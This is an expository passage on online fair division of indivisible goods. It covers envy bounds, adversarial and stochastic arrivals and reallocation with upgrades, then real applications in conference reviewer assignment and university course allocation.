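Deliveries may stop at any time, so we want the allocation to be EF1 after every good. Say the first good goes to Ann. Ben must then get the second, or he would have nothing while Ann held two goods he values. Now neither of them can take the third:

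- If Ann gets it, Ben has 5 and values her bundle at 40, or 10 without the third good.
- If Ben gets it, Ann has 10 and values his bundle at 50, or 20 without the third good.

If we had known all three goods at the start, we could have given Ann the first two and Ben the third. Each would have 30, neither would envy the other, and the total of 60 would be the greatest possible.

Giving the first good to Ben would have worked here, but we couldn't have known that before the second good arrived. If the second good had been worth 5 to Ann and 20 to Ben, starting with Ben would have failed in the same way. So no rule can guarantee EF1 after every good. The rule that gives each good to whoever has the fewest goods avoids this problem only because it is limited to values of 0 and 1.

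### How fast envy grows

Since EF1 cannot be guaranteed, researchers study how much envy builds up. They usually assume that each value lies between 0 and 1 and measure the largest envy between any two agents after $T$ goods. They say that envy vanishes over time if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the envy per good approaches zero.

Researchers test what a rule can guarantee by imagining an adversary who chooses the values to make the rule do as badly as possible. The greedy rule does very badly on fairness, because it can give every good to one agent. *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the agent left with nothing values each good at 1/2, so her envy after $T$ goods is $T/2$.

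Giving each good to an agent chosen at random does much better. Benadè and colleagues prove that the adversary's best response is to make every good worth 1 to everyone. With two agents, each good then raises or lowers one agent's envy of the other by 1, like a step in a random walk. After 10,000 goods the gap is under 200 about 95% of the time, whereas the greedy rule's envy could reach 5,000. For $n$ agents the expected envy is at most of order

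$$\sqrt{\frac{T\log T}{n}}.$$

No rule can guarantee envy much below order $\sqrt{T/n}$ against an adversary who sees each decision before choosing the next values. For any $r<1$, such an adversary can force envy of order $(T/n)^{r/2}$.

In the strategy for two agents, the value of the next good depends on how many more goods one agent has received than the other. When they are level, the next good is worth 1 to both. When Ann is one good ahead, it is worth 1 to her but perhaps only 0.41 to Ben, and when she is two ahead, 0.32. If Ann gets one good and Ben the next, his envy rises by 1 and then falls by only 0.41, although they have received the same number of goods. A rule can reduce this remaining envy by letting Ann get further ahead, but her lead also makes Ben envious. Under any rule, one of these two kinds of envy becomes large.

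### What low envy costs

Keeping envy low against an adversary can waste much of the possible value. Suppose 1,000 goods arrive. Ann values each of the first 500 at 1 and each of the last 500 at 0.1, and Ben's values are the reverse. The greedy rule gives each person the 500 goods they value at 1, for a total of 1,000, and neither envies the other.

But if the goods had stopped after 500, Ben would have had nothing and would have envied Ann by 50. With more goods this envy would grow in proportion, so a rule whose envy vanishes has to split the first half almost evenly. It has to split the second half the same way, or Ann would become envious. Each ends up with about 275, and the total is 550.

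*Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (Zeng and Psomas, 2019) extends this idea to $n$ agents. For every rule with vanishing envy, some sequences of goods have another allocation that would give every agent almost $n$ times what she gets on average under the rule. Random allocation already guarantees each agent an average of $1/n$ of her value for all the goods, so no rule with vanishing envy has a better guarantee of this kind.

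### When arriving values follow a pattern

A real food bank has no adversary, and its past deliveries say something about future ones. Zeng and Psomas compare five assumptions about how the values arise:

| How the values arise | Envy between any two agents | Efficiency at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| All values come independently from one distribution | At most one good's worth, or very probably none | Greatest total |
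| Each agent has her own distribution | The same | Pareto optimal |
| Agents' values for the same good may be related | The same | Pareto optimal |
| An adversary fixes all the values in advance | Vanishes over time | No better than random allocation |
| An adversary reacts to each decision | Vanishes over time | No better than random allocation |

The first three rows apply when the number of goods is large and the distribution stays the same. In the first row the greedy rule is enough, except that agents should take turns if every value is identical. In the second and third rows the allocation is Pareto optimal, but its total welfare may be well below the greatest possible.

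To see why, suppose Vera and Will each run a food pantry, and each delivery is equally likely to be fresh food or tins:

| | Fresh food | Tins |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Will | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The greedy rule gives Vera everything. Zeng and Psomas instead plan the allocation as if the expected supply were divisible. Maximising the product of the two values gives Vera all the tins and a sixth of the fresh food, and gives Will the rest. Each load of tins then goes to Vera as it arrives, and each load of fresh food goes to her with probability 1/6.

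This plan leaves Vera indifferent between the two shares, so bad luck would make her envious about half the time. If her chance of fresh food rises to 1/4, then after 1,000 deliveries she expects to value her own loads at 412.5 and Will's at 337.5, and her chance of envying him is about one in 1,000. Will expects to value his own loads at 187.5 and hers at 112.5.

The allocation is Pareto optimal because Will gets the fresh food and values it more, relative to tins, than Vera does. But its expected total is 600, compared with 750 under the greedy rule.

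Zeng and Psomas prove that a suitable adjustment always exists, except between agents who value the goods they share in the same proportions. Those agents form a group, and each good assigned to the group goes to whichever member has received the least value so far. The method requires knowing the distribution in advance, so it suits a food bank with years of records better than a new one.

### Guarantees for each agent's share

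Envy that is small compared with $T$ may still be large for an individual. An envy of 100 is 1% of 10,000 goods, but it could equal the total value of the goods to an agent who wants only 100 of them. Several papers from 2026 therefore study what fraction of a fairness condition can be guaranteed to each agent. An allocation is $\alpha$-PROP1 if each agent would have at least a fraction $\alpha$ of her proportional share after receiving at most one more good.

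Neoh and Teh (2026) prove in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* that no rule can guarantee any positive $\alpha$ against an adversary who reacts to its decisions. This remains true if agents may add any fixed number of goods instead of one, if the number of goods is known in advance, and if at most two agents want each good. No rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1 either, since EF1 is a stronger condition.

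The proof tracks two agents' margins above the required level, each measured in units of the best good that agent didn't get. The adversary keeps sending goods that lower one agent's margin by a fixed amount while keeping the other's within a set range. Once both margins are small enough, the adversary sends a good that both agents want, and the agent who doesn't get it falls below the required level.

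A little information about future goods makes much stronger guarantees possible. If each agent can say at the start how much she will value her favourite good, Neoh and Teh guarantee 19/30 of PROP1, or about 63%, for any number $n$ of agents. The previous guarantee with the same information was $1/n$. If at most $\kappa$ agents want any one good, the guarantee rises to $n/(n+\kappa)$ when that is larger. With ten food banks and at most two wanting each load, it is 10/12, or about 83%.

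If the number of goods is known, their rule can also keep the largest envy to order $\sqrt{T\log n/n}$, with each agent's values scaled so that her favourite good is worth 1. If each agent's total value is known instead, an earlier result gives full PROP1 for any number of agents and EF1 for two, but no positive fraction of EF1 for three or more.

### An adversary who can't see the coin tosses

So far the adversary has been able to watch every decision. Donors don't usually choose what to give by studying who received the last load, so a weaker adversary who fixes the sequence of goods in advance may be more realistic. A deterministic rule gains nothing from this, because the adversary can work out the rule's choices beforehand, but a randomized rule can gain a lot.

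In the three-good example, suppose the sequence is fixed and a coin decides who gets the first good. If Ben gets it, then Ann gets the second, and the allocation is EF1 whoever gets the third. The coin toss therefore leads to an EF1 allocation half the time.

This chance shrinks quickly as the number of agents $n$ grows. Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026) prove in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* that for every random rule there is a sequence on which its chance of achieving any given fraction of EF1 is at most $e^{-cn}$, for some constant $c>0$. The sequence has to contain only a few times as many goods as agents.

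Proportional shares are easier to approximate. Random allocation achieves a fraction of PROP1 of order $1/\log(n/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Cohen and colleagues improve this to order $1/\log\log(n/\delta)$ with a rule that favours agents who have received little relative to their shares. For a million agents and $\delta=1\%$, $\log(n/\delta)$ is about 18 and $\log\log(n/\delta)$ is about 3.

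Hiding the random choices from the adversary also helps when we measure envy by its size. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (2025) shows that envy can then be kept from growing faster than $\sqrt{\log T}$, whereas an adversary who sees every decision can make it grow almost as fast as $\sqrt T$.

### Revising earlier decisions

Some goods can be reallocated later, as when teams that share computer chips pass them on when new ones arrive. Reallocating everything at every step would restore EF1, but Amanatidis and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of the online setting. It could also take away goods that people have come to rely on.

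Huang and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse*, allow only revisions that leave nobody worse off, and they define this in two ways:

- Under item-level upgrades, each agent must keep every good she holds or receive in its place a good she values at least as much. Each replacement can stand in for only one old good, so nobody's number of goods ever falls.
- Under bundle-level upgrades, the total value of each agent's bundle must not fall. One valuable good may then replace several lesser ones.

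Neither definition limits how many goods may move. Item-level upgrades are enough to keep the allocation EF1 after every arrival, by maintaining the result of round-robin on the goods seen so far. When a new good arrives, the agent with the first turn compares it with the good she took on that turn and keeps the one she prefers. The agent with the second turn does the same with the other good, and so on through the existing turns. The good left at the end goes to the agent with the turn added for the new good.

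In the three-good example, suppose Ann has the first and third turns. She gets the first good, then exchanges it for the second, and Ben gets the first. When the third good arrives, Ann takes it on the first turn. Ben prefers to keep what he has, so Ann gets the second good again on the third turn. She has 50 and Ben has 10. This allocation is EF1, and its total of 60 is the greatest possible.

But EF1 and a high total aren't always compatible under item-level upgrades. Suppose a rule must guarantee every agent a fraction $\gamma$ of EF1, meaning that she values her own bundle at least $\gamma$ times as much as any other bundle without its best good. Huang and Teh prove that no deterministic rule can then guarantee more than

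$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(n-1)}$$

of the greatest total. For exact EF1 this is one half with two agents and a tenth with ten. So no pair of positive fractions, one for EF1 and one for the total, works for every number of agents. The limit holds even when the final set of goods has an allocation that is fully EF1 and has the greatest total.

A case with two agents shows why:

1. A watch arrives, worth 1 to both Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann gets it.
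2. Then 100 coins arrive, each worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.001 to Ben. Ann can't lose the watch, because no coin is worth as much to her. Ben can ignore the watch in an EF1 comparison, so he needs at least as many coins as she has. She gets at most 50.
3. Finally, a letter arrives, worth nothing to Ann and 1 to Ben. He can give up only one coin in exchange for it, so Ann ends with at most 51 coins.

The total welfare is then about 48. Giving Ann all the coins and Ben the watch and the letter would cause no envy and raise the total to 92, the greatest possible. With more coins, the achievable fraction of the greatest total approaches one half. If Ben had received the watch in step 1, the adversary would have made the coins valuable to him instead.

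The loss occurs because Ben can't exchange his 50 coins, which are worth only 0.05 to him in total, for one letter. Bundle-level upgrades allow that exchange. Ann would then get all the coins and keep the watch, and the allocation would be EF1 with a total of 92. Huang and Teh prove that, for two agents, bundle-level upgrades can keep the allocation both EFX and Pareto optimal after every arrival. With three or more, the upgrades can still keep it EF1 and give each agent more than half of their maximin share.

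Under item-level upgrades, no deterministic rule can combine any positive fraction of EF1 with Pareto optimality, even for two agents.

### Tracking envy, randomising or waiting

A food bank can't take back food that people have eaten, so it needs a rule that never reassigns goods. The obvious such rule, which tracks envy as goods arrive and gives each one to the most envious agent who wants it, can fail as badly as the greedy rule. Suppose that whenever Ann is the more envious, the next good is worth almost nothing to her and 1 to Ben, and the values are reversed when Ben is. Each good then barely helps its recipient and adds 1 to the other's envy. After 100 goods, each envies the other by about 50.

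A better rule weighs the envy between every pair of agents at once. Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues, in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (2018), write $f_{ij}$ for how much more $i$ values $j$'s bundle than her own, and give each good to whoever makes the following penalty smallest after $t$ goods:

$$\sum_{i\ne j} C^{\,T-t}\,e^{\,s(f_{ij}-\lambda)},\qquad \lambda=10\sqrt{\frac{T\log n}{n}}.$$

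The constants $C$ and $s$ depend only on $n$ and $T$. They ensure that the penalty starts below 1 and that giving the next good to a random agent would not raise it on average. Giving the good to the agent who minimizes the penalty therefore doesn't raise it either, so the penalty stays below 1. If any agent's envy reached $\lambda$ at the end, her term alone would be at least 1, so every agent's final envy is below $\lambda$.

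With two agents and 10,000 goods, $\lambda$ is about 589. The rule uses no randomness, but the coordinator must know the number of goods in advance, and the penalty does not account for the total.

If values are independent draws from one distribution, the coordinator can get a high total and correct the envy later. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* analyses a method that allocates most of the $T$ goods greedily and uses the last ones, on the order of $\sqrt T\log T$, to reduce envy. The final envy very probably stays below a constant that does not depend on $T$. As $T$ grows, the goods used to reduce envy become a smaller fraction of the total.

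Allocating goods at random requires the least from the coordinator, who doesn't need to know the agents' values. Benade and colleagues show that if the values become known only after each good is allocated, random allocation still has vanishing envy, but no deterministic rule does.

Choosing at random among all agents can give goods to agents who don't want them. Choosing only among the agents who want each good avoids this waste. According to Neoh and Teh, it can improve the guaranteed fraction of PROP1 by a factor of up to about $n/\kappa$ when at most $\kappa$ agents want each good. But it can also increase envy, because each good is drawn among fewer agents and luck matters more.

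The coordinator can also wait and allocate the day's donations together. Taking turns within each batch keeps the envy from that batch to one good, but if the same agent always picks last, it can add up from day to day. Benade and colleagues avoid this by lining up each batch of $m$ goods and dividing the line so that nobody would be envious if goods could be split. Each agent then has at most two split goods, and a penalty like the one above decides who gets them. The envy is at most of order

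$$\sqrt{\frac{T\log n}{m}}.$$

When goods arrive one at a time, the corresponding bound has $n$ in place of $m$, so waiting improves the guarantee only when a batch contains considerably more goods than there are agents. Finding the right division of the line may take a lot of computing, and the bound does not account for food that spoils during the wait.

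## Reviewer assignment and course drafts in practice

A food bank has to allocate each load before it knows what comes next. Conferences and universities have an easier problem, because they know every paper, reviewer, student and course seat before they start. They also keep records, so researchers can measure how much total welfare is lost by allocating fairly in real cases.

### How conferences match reviewers to papers

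A scientific conference sends each submitted paper to a few experts for review. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers. That makes about 441 million possible pairs of paper and reviewer, which is why large conferences leave most of the matching to software.

In reviewer assignment, the papers are the agents and the reviewers are the goods. Payan and Zick (2021) defend this choice in *I Will Have Order! Optimizing Orders for Fair Reviewer Assignment*, arguing that papers benefit from good reviewers, while most people regard reviewing as a chore.

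The software first scores how well each reviewer fits each paper. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe one formula in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, a paper about a large artificial intelligence conference. The formula takes a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the paper's text resembles the reviewer's past work, and raises it to a power that depends on the reviewer's bid for the paper. If the text score is 0.5, an eager reviewer scores $0.5^{0.25}$, or about 0.84. A reviewer who made no bid scores 0.5, and an unwilling one scores $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million.

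The usual method then maximises the sum of the scores. Let $S_{p,r}$ be the score of reviewer $r$ for paper $p$, and let $x_{p,r}$ be 1 if $r$ reviews $p$ and 0 otherwise. As Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) set it out in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, the problem is

$$\max \sum_{p,r} S_{p,r}\,x_{p,r}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_r x_{p,r}=\ell_p,\qquad \sum_p x_{p,r}\le u_r.$$

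Each paper $p$ needs exactly $\ell_p$ reviews, each reviewer $r$ takes at most $u_r$ papers, and $x_{p,r}$ must be 0 if $p$ and $r$ have a conflict of interest. The greedy rule ignores these limits, so it would give some papers too many reviewers and others none. A computer can still find the best assignment quickly, because standard methods solve the version that allows fractions of a reviewer, and that version always has a best solution without fractions. Aziz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2015), in *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods*, also find the greatest total quickly when every agent must receive the same number of goods.

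Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018) show in *PeerReview4All* how this method can treat a paper badly. In their example, each paper needs one reviewer and each reviewer takes one paper:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper a | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper b | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper c | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Assigning reviewer 1 to paper a, reviewer 2 to b and reviewer 3 to c gives the greatest total, 1.5, but leaves paper b with a reviewer who knows nothing about its subject. Exchanging reviewers 2 and 3 lowers the total to 1.45 and raises the lowest score from 0 to 0.2. Both assignments are EF1 because no paper has more than one reviewer, so the EF1 test doesn't detect the problem. Stelmakh and colleagues expect papers outside the mainstream to suffer most, since few reviewers score well on them.

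Sometimes an assignment can be made fairer without lowering total welfare. Kobren, Saha and McCallum (2019), in *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints*, give an example with four papers that need two reviewers each and four reviewers who take two papers each. Two reviewers score 0.9 on every paper and the other two score 0.1. Every assignment has a total score of 4, but one gives two papers 1.8 each and the other two 0.2 each, while another gives every paper 1.

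### Protecting the worst-matched papers

Stelmakh and colleagues maximise the lowest score of any paper, counting the scores of all its reviewers together. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, even with two reviewers per paper and only three possible scores. Their method, PeerReview4All, finds an approximate answer:

1. Choose a number $k$, from 1 up to the number of reviewers each paper needs.
2. Allow paper–reviewer pairs one at a time, from the highest score down, until every paper can have $k$ reviewers within the load limits.
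3. Fill each paper's remaining places in the same way.
4. Do this for every $k$, and keep the assignment whose worst-matched paper has the highest score.
5. Fix the reviewers of that paper, and repeat the process for the others.

With four reviewers per paper, the method guarantees that the lowest score is at least a quarter of the best possible. Stelmakh and colleagues tested it on a reconstruction of a 2018 machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. The lowest score rose 25%, from 0.12 to 0.15, while the total fell by 2%. The new lowest score was at least 98% of the best possible.

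Kobren and colleagues instead maximize the total while requiring every paper to reach a minimum score $T$. This problem is also NP-hard, so their method FairIR solves a version that allows fractions of reviewers, fixes the values that come out whole, drops a few constraints and solves it again. The final total is at least as large as that of any assignment that meets all the requirements, but a paper may miss the minimum by up to the highest score of any single pair, and a reviewer's load may miss its limits by one paper. A faster method, FairFlow, starts from the assignment with the greatest total and moves reviewers from the best-matched papers to the worst-matched, but has no such guarantee.

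Payan and Zick use round-robin, in which papers take turns picking reviewers. Ordinary round-robin can fail EF1 here because a paper can't have the same reviewer twice. Suppose paper P scores reviewers r, s and t at 10, 9 and 8 and everyone else at 0. Reviewer r can take two papers, while s and t can take one each. Paper Q picks first and prefers s, then t, then r.

- Q takes s, and P takes r.
- Q takes t, which leaves P with reviewers who are worth nothing to it.
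- Q takes r as well.

P values its own reviewers at 10 and Q's at 27, or 17 without r. P would have taken another copy of r on its second turn, but that wasn't allowed.

Payan and Zick add a check to prevent this. Before the program assigns a reviewer to a paper, it checks every other paper for which it has already tried that reviewer. If the assignment would break EF1 for one of them, the program must choose someone else. In the example, Q can't have r. The result is always EF1, but some papers may end up short of reviewers. They conjecture that in some cases no EF1 assignment gives every paper its full number of reviewers.

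The order in which papers take turns affects total welfare, so a greedy algorithm builds the order. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the paper that gives the largest total when the papers on the list take turns.

### What the fairer methods cost

Kobren and colleagues compared the first three methods with the greatest total on data from three conferences. Payan and Zick repeated the comparison with their own method and counted the pairs of papers that failed EF1. These are the results for two years of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), with 2,623 papers in 2017 and 5,062 in 2018. Each paper had three reviewers:

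| Method | 2017: mean score | 2017: lowest score | 2017: EF1 failures | 2018: mean score | 2018: lowest score | 2018: EF1 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 2.08 | 0 | 473,545 | 22.23 | 1.37 | 134 |
| FairIR | 2.05 | 0.27 | 35,262 | 22.18 | 7.19 | 18 |
| PeerReview4All, first round only | 1.96 | 0.77 | 82 | 21.48 | 12.68 | 2 |
| Greedy round-robin | 1.82 | 0 | 0 | 20.83 | 1.78 | 0 |
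| FairFlow | 1.67 | 0.77 | 8,813 | 17.94 | 11.26 | 37 |

The two conferences used different scales for their scores. In 2017, about 7% of the ordered pairs of papers failed EF1 under the assignment with the greatest total welfare.

PeerReview4All lost about 6% of the total in 2017 and 3% in 2018, but it removed nearly all the EF1 failures and, in 2018, raised the lowest score ninefold. FairIR lost less than 2% in both years but did less for the worst-off paper. FairFlow lost about a fifth, which seems hard to justify when PeerReview4All did as well or better for the worst-off paper.

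Greedy round-robin was the only method with no EF1 failures, and it lost 12% in 2017 and 6% in 2018. It did not help the worst-matched papers much, and in 2017 three papers had a score of 0. Its total envy over all pairs of papers in 2018 was 28,840, compared with 1,367 for PeerReview4All. EF1 ignores one reviewer in each comparison, which can be a large part of the score when each paper has three reviewers. For this problem, the lowest score seems a better guide than EF1.

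The third conference, on medical imaging, had 118 papers and 177 reviewers who could each review four. All five assignments were EF1, including the one with the greatest total, and the fairer methods lost at most about 2% of that total. One likely reason is spare capacity. The conference needed 354 reviews and its reviewers could have written 708, so a good reviewer for one paper was often not needed elsewhere. By contrast, CVPR in 2017 needed 7,869 reviews of a possible 8,238.

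Kobren and colleagues also required each reviewer at the medical conference to take at least two papers. This left no slack, because 177 reviewers with two papers each write exactly the 354 reviews needed. The greatest total fell by 26%, and at least one paper had a score of 0. FairIR then raised the lowest score to 0.35 and reduced the total by another 3%. Sharing the work evenly among reviewers therefore reduced the total much more than raising the lowest paper score did.

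These losses are much smaller than the worst cases. The price of EF1 can grow with the square root of the number of agents, which is about 51 for 2,623 papers. But the example that shows this growth depends on a few agents who each take many goods, and a conference gives every paper the same number of reviewers. Payan and Zick's guarantee for their greedy order is also far below the actual result. With their estimates for CVPR 2017, it ensures only about 1/2,600 of the best round-robin total, whereas the actual total was 88% of the greatest possible under any method.

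Nobody knows which papers deserve acceptance, so it is hard to tell whether better-matched reviewers lead to better decisions. In 2014 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent a tenth of its papers to two separate groups of reviewers, and Kobren and colleagues report that the groups disagreed on 25.9% of them.

Stelmakh and colleagues therefore ran a test with known answers. They asked 80 online workers to name the countries of 60 flags, with workers standing in for reviewers and flags for papers. A worker's score for a flag was the share of eight other flags from the same region that the worker had named correctly. Three workers then decided each flag's country by majority vote. Over 1,000 simulated rounds, the vote was wrong for 39.4% of flags with random assignment, 11.3% with the assignment that had the greatest total score, and 10.5% with PeerReview4All. PeerReview4All, the fairer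 method, was slightly more accurate, though naming a flag is much simpler than judging a research paper.

### What large conferences do now

Maximising the total is still the standard method. Xu, Fang and colleagues write on the NeurIPS blog that it is the default in OpenReview, a widely used conference system, and that NeurIPS has used it in past years. AAAI also used it in 2025.

For 2026, AAAI adopted the method from *A Unified Framework*. It first gives each paper–reviewer pair a probability, capped so that a reviewer colluding with an author can't be sure of getting that author's paper. The objective rewards a mix of regions among a paper's reviewers and penalises giving a paper to past co-authors or letting two people who bid on each other's papers review them. A lottery that respects the load limits then produces the assignment.

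In the first phase, the program matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers in under 30 minutes. Cui and colleagues report that it kept 97.2% of the greatest total. Mutual reviewing pairs fell from 950 under the standard method to 0, and co-author pairs fell from 1,028 to 158.

The 2.8% loss was similar to the loss from helping the worst-matched papers in the earlier tests, but AAAI accepted it to meet other goals. Nothing in the objective raises the lowest score, although each paper did get one senior reviewer. Speed may be part of the reason. A single round of PeerReview4All took about 2.4 hours on the 5,062 papers of CVPR 2018, and Payan and Zick's method took about 18 hours on the smaller 2017 data.

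### The Harvard course draft

Harvard Business School has used a draft since the mid-1990s to allocate about 9,000 places in elective courses to about 900 second-year students. Each student submits a ranking of the courses, and a computer picks for the students in turn, one course at a time. The order is random in the first round and reverses in every later round. Afterwards, students can exchange courses for others that still have places.

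The draft is a form of round-robin, but a student can't use two places in the same course, so it can fail EF1 for the same reason as round-robin with reviewers.

Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, studied the draft for the 2005–2006 academic year. They compared the rankings students submitted to the draft with the students' answers to an earlier survey by the school, which they argue were honest. This let them see how students misreported and simulate the draft with honest rankings.

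Students moved popular courses up their lists and unpopular ones down, to save their early turns for courses that would fill up. Budish and Cantillon found that 82.2% of students submitted rankings consistent with this kind of planning.

Students' strategic planning made popular courses fill up sooner. It also left room for mutually beneficial trades, and a computer search found such trades involving 84% of the students and 15% of the places. Nearly half of the students were clearly worse off than if everyone had been honest about their preferences, and only 5% were clearly better off.

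Budish and Cantillon also simulated random serial dictatorship, in which students come up in random order and each chooses a whole schedule at once. Honesty is always the best policy under this rule, and no exchange afterwards could help one student without hurting another. The draft still did better, even with all the misreporting:

| | Students who got their favourite course | Average rank of a student's ten courses |
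|---|---|---|
| Draft with honest rankings | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft as students actually used it | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

A lower average rank is better, and the best possible is 5.5, for a student who gets her ten favourite courses. Misreporting worsened the average rank by 0.59 places, and serial dictatorship would have worsened it by another 0.59.

Budish and Cantillon call the reason callousness. A student with an early turn picks her last few courses without regard to whether they are someone else's favourites. Suppose four courses have one place each, and Vera and Will each need two. Vera ranks the courses a, b, c, d, and Will ranks them b, d, c, a. If Vera chooses both of her courses first, she takes a and b, and Will gets d and c. In the draft, Vera gets a and c, and Will gets b and d. Vera therefore gets her third choice instead of her second, and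 Will gets his first instead of his third.

Here the fairer procedure did not reduce total welfare, at least by these measures. Rankings don't show how much more a student values one course than another, but the comparison gave the same result whether students cared about the average rank or mainly about their favourite course. The published version of the study, Budish and Cantillon (2012), also proposes a new draft designed to reduce the losses from misreporting.

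The worst cases for round-robin are again very different from Harvard's course draft. With 900 agents, even the best order can in theory lose a factor of almost 900 in total welfare, but only if some agents want vastly more goods than others, and at Harvard everyone takes about ten courses.

### A test of fair course allocation in Massachusetts

Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, tested several rules on courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They surveyed computer science students about 96 courses for autumn 2024 and got 700 usable responses from a department of 2,308. Students rated each course from 1 to 8, and the researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no values by counting only each student's highest-rated courses.

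They compared four rules:

- the university's own system, a serial dictatorship that lets students in by seniority
- round-robin
- an integer programme that fills the greatest possible number of places with students who want them
- Yankee Swap, in which the student with the fewest courses goes next and may take a place from someone who can replace it.

In 100 simulated cases with 471 students each, Yankee Swap filled as many places as the integer programme and more than round-robin or the university's system. Fairness did not reduce the total, as expected from the theory for matroid rank values, which these students' values nearly are. Yankee Swap always gave every student at least one wanted course. The integer programme left some students with none, and the university's system left 23 with none on average, about 5%.

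The integer programme was too slow for more than 500 students, so the researchers tested the other three rules on the full department, adding artificial students modelled on the survey. About 110 students got no wanted course under the university's system and about 40 got none under round-robin, while every student again got at least one under Yankee Swap. Most students got three or four courses under Yankee Swap, and none got six.

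The real system may be less fair than the simulated one, because students who register early often take more courses than they intend to keep. But yes-or-no values don't distinguish a course a student loved from one she merely accepted. University staff also pointed out that the present system spares students from reporting all their preferences and lets them know their schedules as soon as they finish registering.
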